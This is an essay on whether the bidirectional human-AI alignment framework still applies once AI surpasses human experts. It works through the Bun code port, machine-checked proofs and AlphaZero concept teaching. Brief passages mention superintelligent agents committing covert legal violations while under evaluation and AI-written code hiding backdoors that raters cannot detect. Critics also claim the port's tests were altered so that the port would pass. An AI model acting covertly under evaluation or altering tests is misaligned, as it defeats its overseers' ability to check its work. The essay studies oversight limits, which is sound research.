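# Whether bidirectional human-AI alignment applies to superhuman AI systems

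## What bidirectional alignment claims, and why superhuman AI is a problem for it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Most of its methods change the AI. People specify what they want, for instance by writing down principles or rating answers, and developers train the system until its behaviour matches.

The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model tries out answers, people rate them, and training reinforces the answers they liked. The raters set the standard, and the method doesn't account for changes in them. A group of researchers led by Hua Shen, a computer scientist at NYU Shanghai, thinks this is too simple, because using AI changes how people think, write and decide, which alters what they then want from it. They argue that alignment therefore runs in two directions and that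 people also need to adjust, an idea they call bidirectional human-AI alignment.

*Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon et al., 2025), a tutorial for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, motivates bidirectional alignment with everyday failures: autonomous cars that crash, writing assistants that produce misinformation, and image generators that reproduce stereotypes. People can usually work out what went wrong in these cases. When an AI does work that no human expert can match, it is much less clear what people's side of alignment amounts to, and there is a short argument that it amounts to very little.

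### The framework

In *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) set out the current version of the framework, which first circulated as a preprint in 2024. They based it on a systematic review of 411 papers in human-computer interaction, natural language processing, machine learning and neighbouring fields, selected from 34,213 publications dated between January 2019 and January 2024 and coded by thirteen researchers. The framework therefore organizes what researchers had studied by early 2024. The reviewers noted that in most of the work on collaboration, the AI was an assistant less capable than its user.

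The definition covers "two interconnected alignment processes". Aligning AI with humans (the AI-to-human direction) means integrating human specifications into the training, steering and customizing of AI. Aligning humans with AI (the human-to-AI direction) means supporting human agency, so that people think critically when they use AI, collaborate with it effectively, and adapt society's approaches to get the most benefit from it. This second direction concerns what people need to be able to do, and doesn't require them to adopt a machine's goals.

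Each direction has two research questions, which Shen and her co-authors break down further.

| Direction | Research question | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-to-human | 1. Which human values matter for alignment, and how do people specify them? | Kinds of value; ways of expressing values to an AI |
| AI-to-human | 2. How can developers integrate those values into AI? | General values; values of particular people or groups; evaluation; platforms |
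| Human-to-AI | 3. How might people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI? | Understanding AI; thinking critically about it |
| Human-to-AI | 4. How do people and society change their behaviour in response to AI? | Collaborating with AI in different roles; AI's effects on people and society; ways of measuring those effects |

These contain 11 sub-questions and 27 "dimensions", which are topics such as explicit human feedback or trust in AI decisions. Thirteen of the 27 belong to the human-to-AI direction, so it makes up about half of the framework, at least by this count.

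On the AI side, the group takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values has been used across cultures. People can convey values to a system explicitly, through ratings or written principles, or unintentionally, for example through the options they discard. Developers can also simulate human feedback where real feedback is scarce.

Superhuman AI causes difficulty on the human side of the framework. People are expected to learn how AI works, through training courses or general "AI literacy", and to understand explanations of what a system produced and why. They are also expected to think critically, which includes deciding when to rely on an AI's decision, auditing deployed systems for bias and other harms, and recalibrating, which means revising their mental picture of a system and their trust in it as they see how it performs. The aim is calibrated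 trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system is, so that people rely on it when they should and not otherwise. People also collaborate with AI as an assistant, a partner or a tutor, and societies adapt through regulation, shifts in what the public accepts, and research on how AI affects them.

The tutorial also lists the roles people play in relation to AI. They design, oversee and work alongside AI systems, and they are also "subjects" of AI, open to persuasion, bias and manipulation.

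### What counts as superhuman

A superhuman system is an AI that outperforms the best human experts. A narrow superhuman system does so in one domain, as AlphaGo did in Go, and a general one does so in nearly all domains. Authors differ on how general a system must be to count as superintelligent. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes superintelligence as superhuman performance in "several domains", which would include systems that are far from general.

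AI will probably be superhuman in only some domains for a time before it is superhuman in general. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team (its group for aligning systems smarter than people), expects capabilities to be "spikey". The first systems able to automate AI research might already be superhuman at coding and mathematics while they lag at skills such as planning and coordination. A person could then be unable to follow such a system's code but still be a good critic of its plans. So any limit on the human-to-AI direction would arrive in some domains before others.

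Aschenbrenner also separates "quantitatively" from "qualitatively" superhuman work. A million lines of complex code is quantitatively superhuman because it is more than anyone can read, though each line may be ordinary. Qualitatively superhuman work is like quantum physics to someone who knows only Newton's physics, because reading more of it does not help them understand it.

The definition of superhuman AI concerns only performance, so people may still be able to judge a superhuman system's work. A machine that factors large numbers faster than any mathematician is superhuman at factoring, but anyone with a calculator can check its answer by multiplying the factors together. The argument against applying bidirectional alignment to superhuman AI therefore depends on a further claim, that people cannot check the work of systems that outperform them.

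### The objection

The argument below is a reconstruction that combines the framework's account of what people should do with a familiar worry about supervision from AI safety research.

1. The human-to-AI direction consists of people understanding, critiquing, collaborating with and adapting to AI.
2. Understanding, critique and calibrated trust require people who can follow the AI's work or check it.
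3. Superhuman systems will exceed people's ability to follow or check their work.
4. So for such systems the human-to-AI direction lapses, or shrinks to adaptation without understanding.

Premise 1 rests on the definition of bidirectional alignment, which has been worded in several ways. The tutorial describes people "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to" AI, which is nearly the same wording as premise 1. The position paper's definition keeps critical thinking, collaboration and adaptation but omits "understanding". *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a workshop proposal for CHI 2026, the main conference on human-computer interaction, describes people who "critically engage with, recalibrate, and evolve alongside" AI. The least detailed version is in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the description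 of a workshop at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. It presents alignment as an ongoing, reciprocal process in which "both humans and AI systems" adapt over time.

Bidirectional alignment seems to require more than mutual adaptation, though that last wording could be read as asking for nothing else. On that reading, superhuman AI would pose no difficulty, because people will certainly adapt to it somehow. But a population that had simply got used to doing whatever an AI recommended would also count as aligned in the human-to-AI direction, and Shen and her colleagues can hardly mean that. Their research question 3 asks how people learn to explain and critique AI. Their agenda for future work also includes "safeguarding co-adaptation", under which people should be able to identify an AI's strategies, both its intermediate steps and its final aims, and intervene in them. So premise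 1 seems fair to the framework, even where a particular sentence leaves out one of the four verbs.

Premise 2 adds calibrated trust, which is not among the four activities in premise 1. The two premises are connected because the framework places trust and reliance under critical thinking. In the phrase "follow or check", following a piece of work means tracing how it reaches its result, and checking it means judging the result by some other means, as with the factored number. Premise 2 requires only one of these, so it is fairly modest, but this makes premise 3 harder to establish, because the argument then needs a system whose work people can neither follow nor check.

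Aschenbrenner gave an early, vivid statement of premise 3 in June 2024. With billions of vastly superhuman agents at work, he wrote, people would be "like first graders trying to supervise people with multiple doctorates". He argued that RLHF breaks down when human raters can't judge what a system produces. Suppose a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater couldn't tell whether the code contains a security backdoor, so the developer wouldn't know whether to reinforce or penalize the behavior. Aschenbrenner saw early signs of this problem in AI companies hiring expert software engineers to rate code, and in pay for labelling work rising from a few dollars to roughly $100 an hour for graduate-level science questions.

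Aschenbrenner is writing about the AI-to-human direction, and worries that people will be unable to train such systems. Bidirectional alignment is not his subject, but the human-to-AI direction also requires people to be able to evaluate what an AI produces. A user who cannot tell whether the code has a backdoor cannot critique it or know how much to trust it. So if premise 3 is true, it is a problem for both directions.

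He treats the gap as a matter of degree. For the first somewhat-superhuman systems, he replaces the first grader with a smart high schooler supervising a PhD graduate, which is much less hopeless. He also points out that judging work is easier than producing it. A paper that takes months or years to write takes a couple of hours to assess, though longer if the author has committed fraud. This helps only up to a point, he argues, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably catch a misbehaving GPT-4. He thinks the overall problem is solvable, but he is frightened that AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in perhaps less than a year. Kannegieter (2024), writing for Lawfare, objected that the essay's case for imminent human-level AI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. That is a reasonable objection to the dates, but premise 3 would still hold on a slower timetable,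 which would mostly give people longer to prepare.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, gives a later version of the premise. It warns that superintelligent agents under evaluation might avoid overt violations of the law and commit covert ones that people cannot readily detect. It also cites Alan Turing's remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what goes on inside it. Turing's point is true of much weaker machines too, and it does not establish premise 3 on its own, because people who cannot see inside a system may still be able to judge its output. Covert violations are more worrying because checking the output would not readily reveal them either.

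*Co-Alignment* (2025) draws a much more optimistic lesson from superhuman play. AlphaGo's strategies went against human intuition but were very good, and the paper argues that people and AI should adapt to each other because an AI held to existing human habits could never offer such strategies. In its experiments, mutual adaptation improved its measure of synergy by 46% and robustness under unfamiliar conditions by 23%. But the experiments used surrogates instead of human partners, so they don't show whether people would come to understand an AI that is better than they are. The results make mutual adaptation plausible as a design for collaboration, but they barely affect the case for premise 3.

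If all three premises hold, the loss would be uneven, which is why the conclusion has two halves. Research question 3, on perceiving, explaining and critiquing AI, would lose most of its content. Much of research question 4 would remain, because a government can regulate AI, and researchers can survey public opinion or track changes in social relationships, without anyone following a particular system's reasoning. People would go on adapting, but of the four roles in the tutorial, they would largely lose that of overseer while remaining subjects as much as before. In Aschenbrenner's bleak picture of that situation, people understand only what the systems explain to them, as one explains things to a child, and have to trust that the explanation is honest. *Co-Alignment*, though optimistic, raises the related concern that AI systems which adapt together with people also actively shape human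 behaviour, and that somebody has to decide how much of this is acceptable. People have some say in that decision when they can criticise the system, and would lose much of it if they adapted without understanding the system.

There are three kinds of reply. The first denies premise 2 and holds that people can reasonably trust or criticise a system whose work they can neither follow nor check, much as patients do with surgeons. The second denies premise 3 and holds that what people can follow and check will grow along with AI, because they learn from it or because other AI systems help them check its work (the aim of research on scalable oversight). The third accepts the conclusion and rebuilds the framework around something other than understanding. Super co-alignment, for example, proposes that humans and a superintelligence should shape shared values together.

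## Whether the framework assumes an AI of roughly human competence

Shen and her colleagues may not have meant their framework to cover superhuman AI, though the objection and most replies to it assume they did. If they had in mind an AI about as capable as its users, or less capable, then superhuman systems are outside the framework's scope, and critics hardly need a premise about what people can follow to argue that it doesn't apply to them.

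The texts mostly indicate that any assumption of roughly human competence comes from the studies the group collected, rather than from the definition of bidirectional alignment. In that case, the framework would apply to superhuman AI but would be untested there. If the assumption were part of the definition, applying the framework to superhuman AI would misread it.

### AI capability in the two versions of the review

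Most of the passages that suggest the framework assumes an AI of roughly human competence come from its first version, the 2024 preprint *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. In it, Shen, Knearem and colleagues reported that most studies of collaboration "assumed that AI plays an assistant role, being less capable than humans", though they added that this might change. They wrote that current systems lagged behind humans in many tasks, and they listed collaboration with AI of similar or superior ability among the under-explored topics. In setting out the review's scope, they described general-purpose AI as models that aim to do any task about as well as a person.

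Shen and colleagues kept most of this in the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, but they reworded some of it.

| Subject of the passage | 2024 preprint | 2025 NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in most collaboration studies | An assistant, less capable than people | "Subordinate or assistive" |
| Working with AI of equal or superior ability | Under-explored | Still a gap, with little work on AI that surpasses people in certain domains |
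| Current AI compared with people | Lags behind in many tasks | Same wording |
| Validating outputs for tasks beyond people's abilities | Research needed | Same wording |
| AI tutors | Can outperform people in some tasks | Give tailored feedback and practice, with no comparison of ability |

The change in the first row matters because a subordinate system can be far better at a task than the person giving it orders. A chess engine assists the player who consults it and would beat that player in nearly every game. The 2025 wording describes who is in charge, whereas the 2024 wording described who was more capable, so only the 2024 wording gives much support to the claim that the framework assumes an AI of roughly human competence. The sentence about AI lagging behind people described the systems of 2024 and is now out of date, but the group carried it over unchanged.

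It is also hard to say how many studies "most" refers to. Two researchers coded each paper for the dimensions it touched on, agreeing 78% of the time, but the AI's ability relative to its user was not one of those dimensions. The nearest were the AI's roles as assistant, partner or tutor. The statement is therefore the reviewers' judgement after reading 411 papers, which is valuable evidence but not a count.

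There is also plenty of evidence that the framework doesn't assume an AI of roughly human competence. Neither version's definition mentions how capable the AI is. One sub-question in the taxonomy asks how people collaborate with AI of "differing capability levels", so the group expected those levels to vary. Both versions also directly discuss AI that is more capable than its users, in a passage on how people and society should adapt. Shen and colleagues call for systems that let people use AI "with capabilities surpassing their own", for research on how people can interpret and validate its outputs, and for ways of learning from it. They want people to do this sustainably, without losing their jobs or their sense of purpose.

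The passage's concrete proposals, though, follow its sentence about AI that lags behind people. They are interfaces that let people request step-by-step justifications, tools for verifying an AI's claims, and ways for groups to validate outputs together. For AI that surpasses people, the passage mostly says that research is needed.

The AI tutors are also weaker evidence than they seem that the framework covers superhuman systems. According to Shen and colleagues, they can teach technical skills such as programming and social skills such as public speaking, while performing better than people at some tasks. But a tutor only has to be better than its pupil, and many programmers could check the lessons of one that teaches beginners to code. A confused user of a superhuman system has no such expert to ask. The phrase "surpassing their own" has the same ambiguity, since it could mean an AI that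 is better than this user or one that is better than everyone. The framework clearly covers the first case. It doesn't exclude the second but contains little about it.

### Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment

The framework organizes research and contains no model of two parties adapting to each other. *Co-Alignment*, by Yubo Li and Weiyi Song of Carnegie Mellon University, presents one called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA). The paper doesn't cite Shen's framework, so BiCA is a separate attempt at a similar idea. It is useful here because building a formal model requires specifying what each side does and what counts as success.

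In BiCA a human and an AI act in a shared environment, step by step, and exchange messages from small vocabularies. A third party, the instructor, can step in to guide the human. Each partner follows a policy, written π, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes both policies so as to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A\,[D_{KL}(\pi^A \| \pi^A_0) - \tau_A]_+ + \lambda_H\,[D_{KL}(\pi^H \| \pi^H_0) - \tau_H]_+ + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{IB} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{rep} + \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{teach}$$

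The first term covers performance. It falls as the pair earns more reward, and both partners learn through the same standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The next two terms limit how far each partner's current policy may drift from a reference policy, marked with a zero. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Each partner's budget, τ, is subtracted from the divergence, and the small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If the human's budget is 0.10, a drift of 0.08 brings no penalty, and a drift of 0.15 brings a penalty of 0.05 multiplied by the weight λ. The training algorithm raises λ when a partner is over budget and lowers it when the partner is under, though never below zero.

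The last three terms concern communication. $\mathcal{L}_{IB}$ penalizes high-information messages, which keeps the shared language simple. $\mathcal{L}_{rep}$ combines a distance between distributions with a correlation, and is meant to bring the partners' internal representations closer together. As printed, the distance compares the human's representations with a translation of those same representations into the AI's format, so the AI's representations enter only through the correlation. $\mathcal{L}_{teach}$ counts how often the instructor intervenes, so that the pair learns to manage alone.

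The budgets are the most interesting part for superhuman AI because they set a numerical limit on how much an AI may change a person. But they measure only the size of the change, so a person who picks up a mistaken belief from the AI could use as much budget as one who learns something true. A tight budget on the human side would protect people from a much more capable partner, but it would also keep them from learning much from it. The algorithm can hold the human to a budget only because the "human" in the experiments is a neural network whose weights it updates, and no one can do that to a person.

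There is no separate term for critique, so the human gains from rejecting bad advice only if doing so helps the pair reach the goal. That is reasonable for a navigation game, but it leaves out much of what people are supposed to do under Shen's framework.

### The grid experiment

The main test is a navigation game called MapTalk, played on an 8×8 grid with obstacles on 20% to 30% of its squares. The start and goal are random, and a search confirms that a route exists. The AI moves through the grid but sees only the 3×3 squares around it. The human sees the whole map and guides the AI with compass directions, numbers from one to four, landmarks and a couple of fixed commands, while the AI replies with requests and proposals. Reaching the goal earns 50 points. Each step subtracts 1 point, each collision 5, and each word exchanged 0.05. An episode lasts at most 80 steps.

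The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of episodes with BiCA, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. It also took fewer steps, averaging 53.8 compared with 59.7. Li and Song repeated the runs with different random seeds, and the gap was large compared with the variation between runs.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The baseline kept the human's behaviour fixed, but Li and Song also removed three components: the instructor, the one that invents the shared language, and the one that aligns the two sets of representations. The 15-point difference therefore reflects all of these changes together, and the human side's adaptation may account for most of it or only a little. They also report a 230% advantage in "mutual adaptation", which is not very informative because the baseline had no means of adapting mutually.

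The appendix raises a more serious doubt. To see which parts of the method matter, Li and Song tested fifteen variants of it, which reached the goal in only 3.1% to 15.6% of episodes. By their account, these runs used the same environment and step limit as the main experiment, yet even a variant with a mild change, a larger hidden layer, succeeded less than 10% of the time. They don't explain why. All fifteen success rates are also multiples of 1/32 (3.1% is 1/32 and 15.6% is 5/32), but the appendix describes 500 episodes per variant, which could not produce those numbers. Four variants score exactly 0.500 on both of the paper's alignment measures, which looks more like a default value than a measurement. Perhaps these were short trial runs that ended up in the table. It seems wise not to rely on the 85.5% figure until somebody reproduces it.

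Even if the result is sound, it provides little evidence about superhuman AI, partly because a network played the human. The network held a table of message conventions, which it updated with a probability of 10% when the AI or the instructor sent it something, and it garbled 5% of its words. Li and Song call this behaviour cognitively plausible, but they list the absence of real participants and the short episodes among their limitations. A network like this can adapt to a partner, but it can't be puzzled by one, lose confidence in its own judgement, or defer because the partner has usually been right.

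The larger problem is that the partners in MapTalk see different things, but neither has an obvious advantage in skill. Li and Song open with AlphaGo, whose moves grandmasters at first dismissed as errors and later recognized as profound. AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the champion it defeated, had the same information, and AlphaGo could do more with it. In MapTalk the human sees more than the AI. Like a passenger with a map directing a driver through an unfamiliar town, the human can tell at any moment whether the AI is heading the right way. A person supervising a superhuman system might be unable to do that.

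A closer test would give both partners the same map and make the problem too hard for the human to solve, so that the AI's route looked wrong even to someone who could see every square. Researchers could then check whether the human learns why the route works or only learns to go along with it. MapTalk can't distinguish these outcomes because it measures success by whether the goal is reached.

A second experiment comes a little closer. The AI suggests regions of an abstract space of simple shapes, the human picks points there, and a hidden rule scores them. After ten sessions of 100 interactions each, the two sets of representations had a correlation of 0.68. The paper gives no baseline for that figure, and the partners again had no known difference in ability.

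### Which activities need rough parity

The criticism that the framework assumes an AI of roughly human competence applies more to some parts of the human-to-AI direction than to others. Understanding, critique, collaboration and adaptation depend to different degrees on the person being about as good at the task as the AI.

Understanding an AI system can mean having general AI literacy or understanding a particular output. General literacy doesn't require people to be as competent as the system, just as people can know a fair amount about aircraft without being able to design one. Understanding a particular output is more demanding. It doesn't require equal competence either, because people can often follow a solution they couldn't have found, but they must know the subject well enough for an explanation to help.

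Shen and colleagues found that many studies of how people adjust to AI focus on explaining the system's decisions, while few cover teaching general AI literacy. So researchers have worked mostly on the kind of understanding that people would risk losing first with a superhuman system.

Explanations can also fail when the AI is no more capable than its users. The preprint cites an earlier study by Shen and Huang, in which explanations that AI developers considered effective did not help people detect a system's errors. If that is common, some of the difficulty people have in understanding AI comes from bad explanations rather than superhuman ability, and better explanations might help even with stronger systems.

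Critique depends more than the others do on the person and the AI being about equally competent, at least when the question is whether an answer is right. Shen and colleagues describe critical thinking as comparing one's mental model of the AI with one's own, to judge whether the AI is behaving rationally and ethically. That works well when the person is usually right. When the AI is much better, a mismatch may only show that the person is wrong, as it did for the grandmasters who took AlphaGo's moves for mistakes. Such a critic will raise false alarms and may eventually stop raising alarms at all. But some critique doesn't rely on this comparison. An auditor doesn't have to be better at hiring than a hiring system to check whether it rejects more women than men, and people can object to a system's purpose without understanding how it works.

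How a gap in ability affects collaboration depends on the AI's role. A person usually has to judge an assistant's output, so a large gap causes trouble even though the person is in charge. A partnership needs each side to contribute something. Shen and colleagues describe it as combining the partners' strengths, and in MapTalk the human's strength was the map. People would still have plenty to offer a narrow superhuman system outside its domain, but their contribution to a general one might shrink to knowing what they want, which is important but would make the partnership unusual. Tutoring is the exception, because it works only if the AI is more capable than the learner.

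Adaptation doesn't require the human and the AI to be equally competent. In MapTalk, the surrogate changed its vocabulary without understanding why the AI preferred the new one.

### Where the assumption comes from

The lack of evidence about more capable AI is partly due to how Shen and colleagues chose their papers. They concentrated on language models and left out games, physical robots, and reinforcement learning that involved no interaction with people. They also excluded agents trained by playing against copies of themselves, reasoning that such agents overfit to their training partners and don't generalize well to humans. That reason is sensible for a review of how people and AI interact, but the filter removed most of the work on Go and chess, where people have the longest experience of machines that are better than any human.

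The review does cite at least one study of superhuman AI, published by Shin in 2023, but lists it under ways of measuring AI's impact on society, not under collaboration. The search also ended in January 2024. The finding that there is little research on collaboration with more capable AI therefore shows only that such work was scarce among papers about language models and their users up to that date.

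The charge that the framework assumes an AI of roughly human competence therefore holds for most of the evidence. BiCA does little to change that, because its one clear inequality favours the human. But the charge does not hold for the definition, which sets no upper limit on the AI's competence. Someone might reply that the definition sets a limit indirectly, because it calls for people to think critically about AI, and they could not do so if the AI were far enough ahead. The preprint's introduction gives this reply some support. In it, Shen and colleagues contrast their view with work on a future artificial general intelligence that acts without human interference, and they want people to be able to identify an AI's risky intentions and stop the resulting behaviour.

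The reply misreads the definition, however. Supporting people's agency and critical thinking is a task for researchers and designers, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that people can already think critically about every system. That aim may turn out to be unreachable for some systems, but the definition still covers them. Whether people could be helped to think critically about an AI more capable than any of them depends on what they can follow and check, and the 411 papers can't settle that.

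## What it means for an AI to be beyond human comprehension

The framework's definition covers AI of any ability, so the objection depends heavily on premise 3, the claim that superhuman systems will exceed people's ability to follow or check their work. But "beyond comprehension" can describe four different conditions, and a system can meet one without meeting the others.

People fall short in production when they could not have come up with a result themselves, in checking when they can't tell whether it is right, and in understanding when they can't see why it is right, even after a patient explanation. They fall short in volume when they could manage any single piece of the work but can't get through all of it in the time they have.

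| Condition | What people cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Come up with the result | AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which surprised him and the commentators |
| Checking | Tell whether it is right | Aschenbrenner's million lines of code in a language the AI invented |
| Understanding | See why it is right, even with help | A chess plan that a grandmaster studied and still did not pick up |
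| Volume | Get through all of it in time | The rewriting of a large program in eleven days |

Every superhuman system meets the production condition by definition, but this alone does little to weaken the human-to-AI direction of alignment. Checking and understanding can fail separately. A school can confirm that a computer-made timetable has no clashes without knowing why chemistry is on Thursday. A reader may follow a historian's argument but have no way to find out whether the documents behind it are genuine. The objection holds only if people can neither check nor understand the work. That can happen even with ordinary work when there is too much of it to read.

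### A million lines of code in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its founder, Jarred Sumner, moved most of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust catches some memory errors that Zig leaves to the programmer. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote nearly all of the new code. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He therefore has an interest in the rewrite looking good, and most of the published figures come from him.

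*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a news report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, describes the port of Bun from Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. The final change added more than a million lines in 6,502 commits (saved batches of edits). At about 590 commits a day, a person reading for ten hours a day would have had roughly one minute for each. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand.

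The port was superhuman only in Aschenbrenner's quantitative sense. A competent programmer could follow any part of it, and a small team could have written it. But the one person supervising it could not have read it all.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Sumner as saying that he instead spent most of the 11 days monitoring the automated workflows, reading their output for problems and prompting Claude to change the procedure when he found one. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents rewrote the code in about two days, with two adversarial reviews of every commit, and then spent around 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped it from compiling. The reviewers were also AI agents, so they may have shared the blind spots of the agents that wrote the code.

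The strongest check was independent of Claude. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the old program and the new one. All of them passed on six platforms before Sumner merged the code. According to Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní*, the developers also kept the Rust close to the Zig so that people could easily compare the two versions.

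There was therefore too much code for people to read, but they could still check much of it, mainly because a port has an unusually exact standard of success. The new program should do what the old one did. Someone who asks an AI for a new program has nothing to compare it with, and would first have to write tests for what the program is meant to do.

The tests also missed 19 known regressions, features that worked before the port and broke afterwards, which the developers say they have fixed. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a more serious complaint from critics, that somebody changed some of the tests so that the Rust version would pass. The developers reply that they deleted and skipped no tests, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint, since a test can be changed without being deleted or skipped. People can investigate it, though, because comparing old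 tests with new ones is a much smaller job than reading a million lines. So is inspecting the roughly 27,000 lines that the port marks as "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its protections.

Tests reveal little about whether code is well designed. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and has a stake in the argument, replied to Sumner the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He writes that his main problem with Bun, from well before the port, was the quality of its code. If he is right, a port that stays close to the original will have inherited much of that problem, even if it passes every test.

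### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematics is the best place to look for work that people can check without understanding it. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on American mathematics policy, recounts a case from May 2026. Scatter *n* points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Let *u(n)* be the largest count that any arrangement of *n* points can reach. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that *u(n)* grows only slightly faster than *n* itself, which mathematicians usually write as

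$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon} \quad \text{for every fixed } \varepsilon > 0, \text{ once } n \text{ is large enough.}$$

To refute this, someone has to find a fixed δ above zero and, for arbitrarily large $n$, arrangements of $n$ points with more than $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs. OpenAI announced on 20 May that one of its general-purpose models had done so, using tools from algebraic number theory developed for other purposes. On the same day, nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, published a companion paper in which they verified the argument and rewrote it in ordinary mathematical language, which first required them to discuss, simplify and improve it.

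Specialists could check and understand this result almost at once, so it was beyond human comprehension only in the sense that nobody had produced it in eighty years.

OpenAI made that kind of response much harder on 6 October 2026, when it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released. If each manuscript were given a team of nine, as the Erdős result was, there would be about 6,500 places to fill. Many of the manuscripts, however, include proofs in Lean, which human referees don't need to check line by line.

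Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which a person or an AI writes a mathematical statement and its proof in fully explicit form. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed logical rules, from the definitions, the axioms and any hypotheses in the statement. Acceptance does not depend on the author's reputation or on how long or strange the argument is.

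Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, mistakenly writes a definition of "prime" that admits every odd number. The theorem is now trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. To catch the mistake, someone who knows what a prime is has to read the definition.

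Park describes two attempts to formalize the Erdős result in Lean that went at least partly wrong, in related ways. In one, an automated system needed number theory that nobody had yet added to Lean's libraries, so it filled the gap with placeholder structures that passed the type checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a formalization, but assumed the two deepest results it relied on as unproven hypotheses. This is legitimate, and anyone can read the hypotheses in the statement. But Lean verified only that the conjecture is false if those two results hold.

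A person can also use a proof checker to confirm that a theorem is true without learning why it is true or anything they could use on the next problem.

Even with these limits, proof checking saves a great deal of work, because people have to judge only the statement, with its definitions and hypotheses, instead of the whole proof. For the Erdős problem these are short, and a good undergraduate could read them. In more abstract fields the statement may depend on layers of definitions that only a few specialists know, and checking it then takes an expert.

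Most of this work on the 722 manuscripts was still to be done on 7 October, when outside mathematicians had had only a day for it. OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. For the results with formal proofs, mathematicians would need to run the proofs, check which hypotheses they assume, and compare each formal statement with the claim made in words. If they succeed, they will have good reason to believe many theorems that possibly no one understands. The human-to-AI direction would then lose understanding but keep calibrated trust, which is a smaller loss than premise 3 predicts. Formal proof can preserve that trust only where there is a precise statement to prove, and nobody can write one in Lean for what it means to run a hospital well.

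### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides the most direct evidence on whether people can understand superhuman work once someone teaches it to them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

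Schut's team treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal state. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers looked for a list of numbers, *v*, that scores the chosen continuation at least as high as a worse one at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

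Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's internal state *t* moves into the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its state at the same depth in the worse line. Minimizing the total size of the entries in *v* pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

This yields many candidates, so the team filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time in the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether each concept was new, keeping only those that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

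Each grandmaster then solved puzzles built on three or four of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

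Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In a first-round puzzle on one concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, provoked a pawn into advancing, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance allowed White to sacrifice the queen later and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained in their own words why provoking the pawn was clever. They had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and solved two of four afterwards.

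The teaching failed for another concept, playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but rejected the right idea in the last one. Schut and her colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently hard or may need more examples. This case illustrates the understanding condition at the top of human ability, though four puzzles a round are too few to show whether more practice would have been enough.

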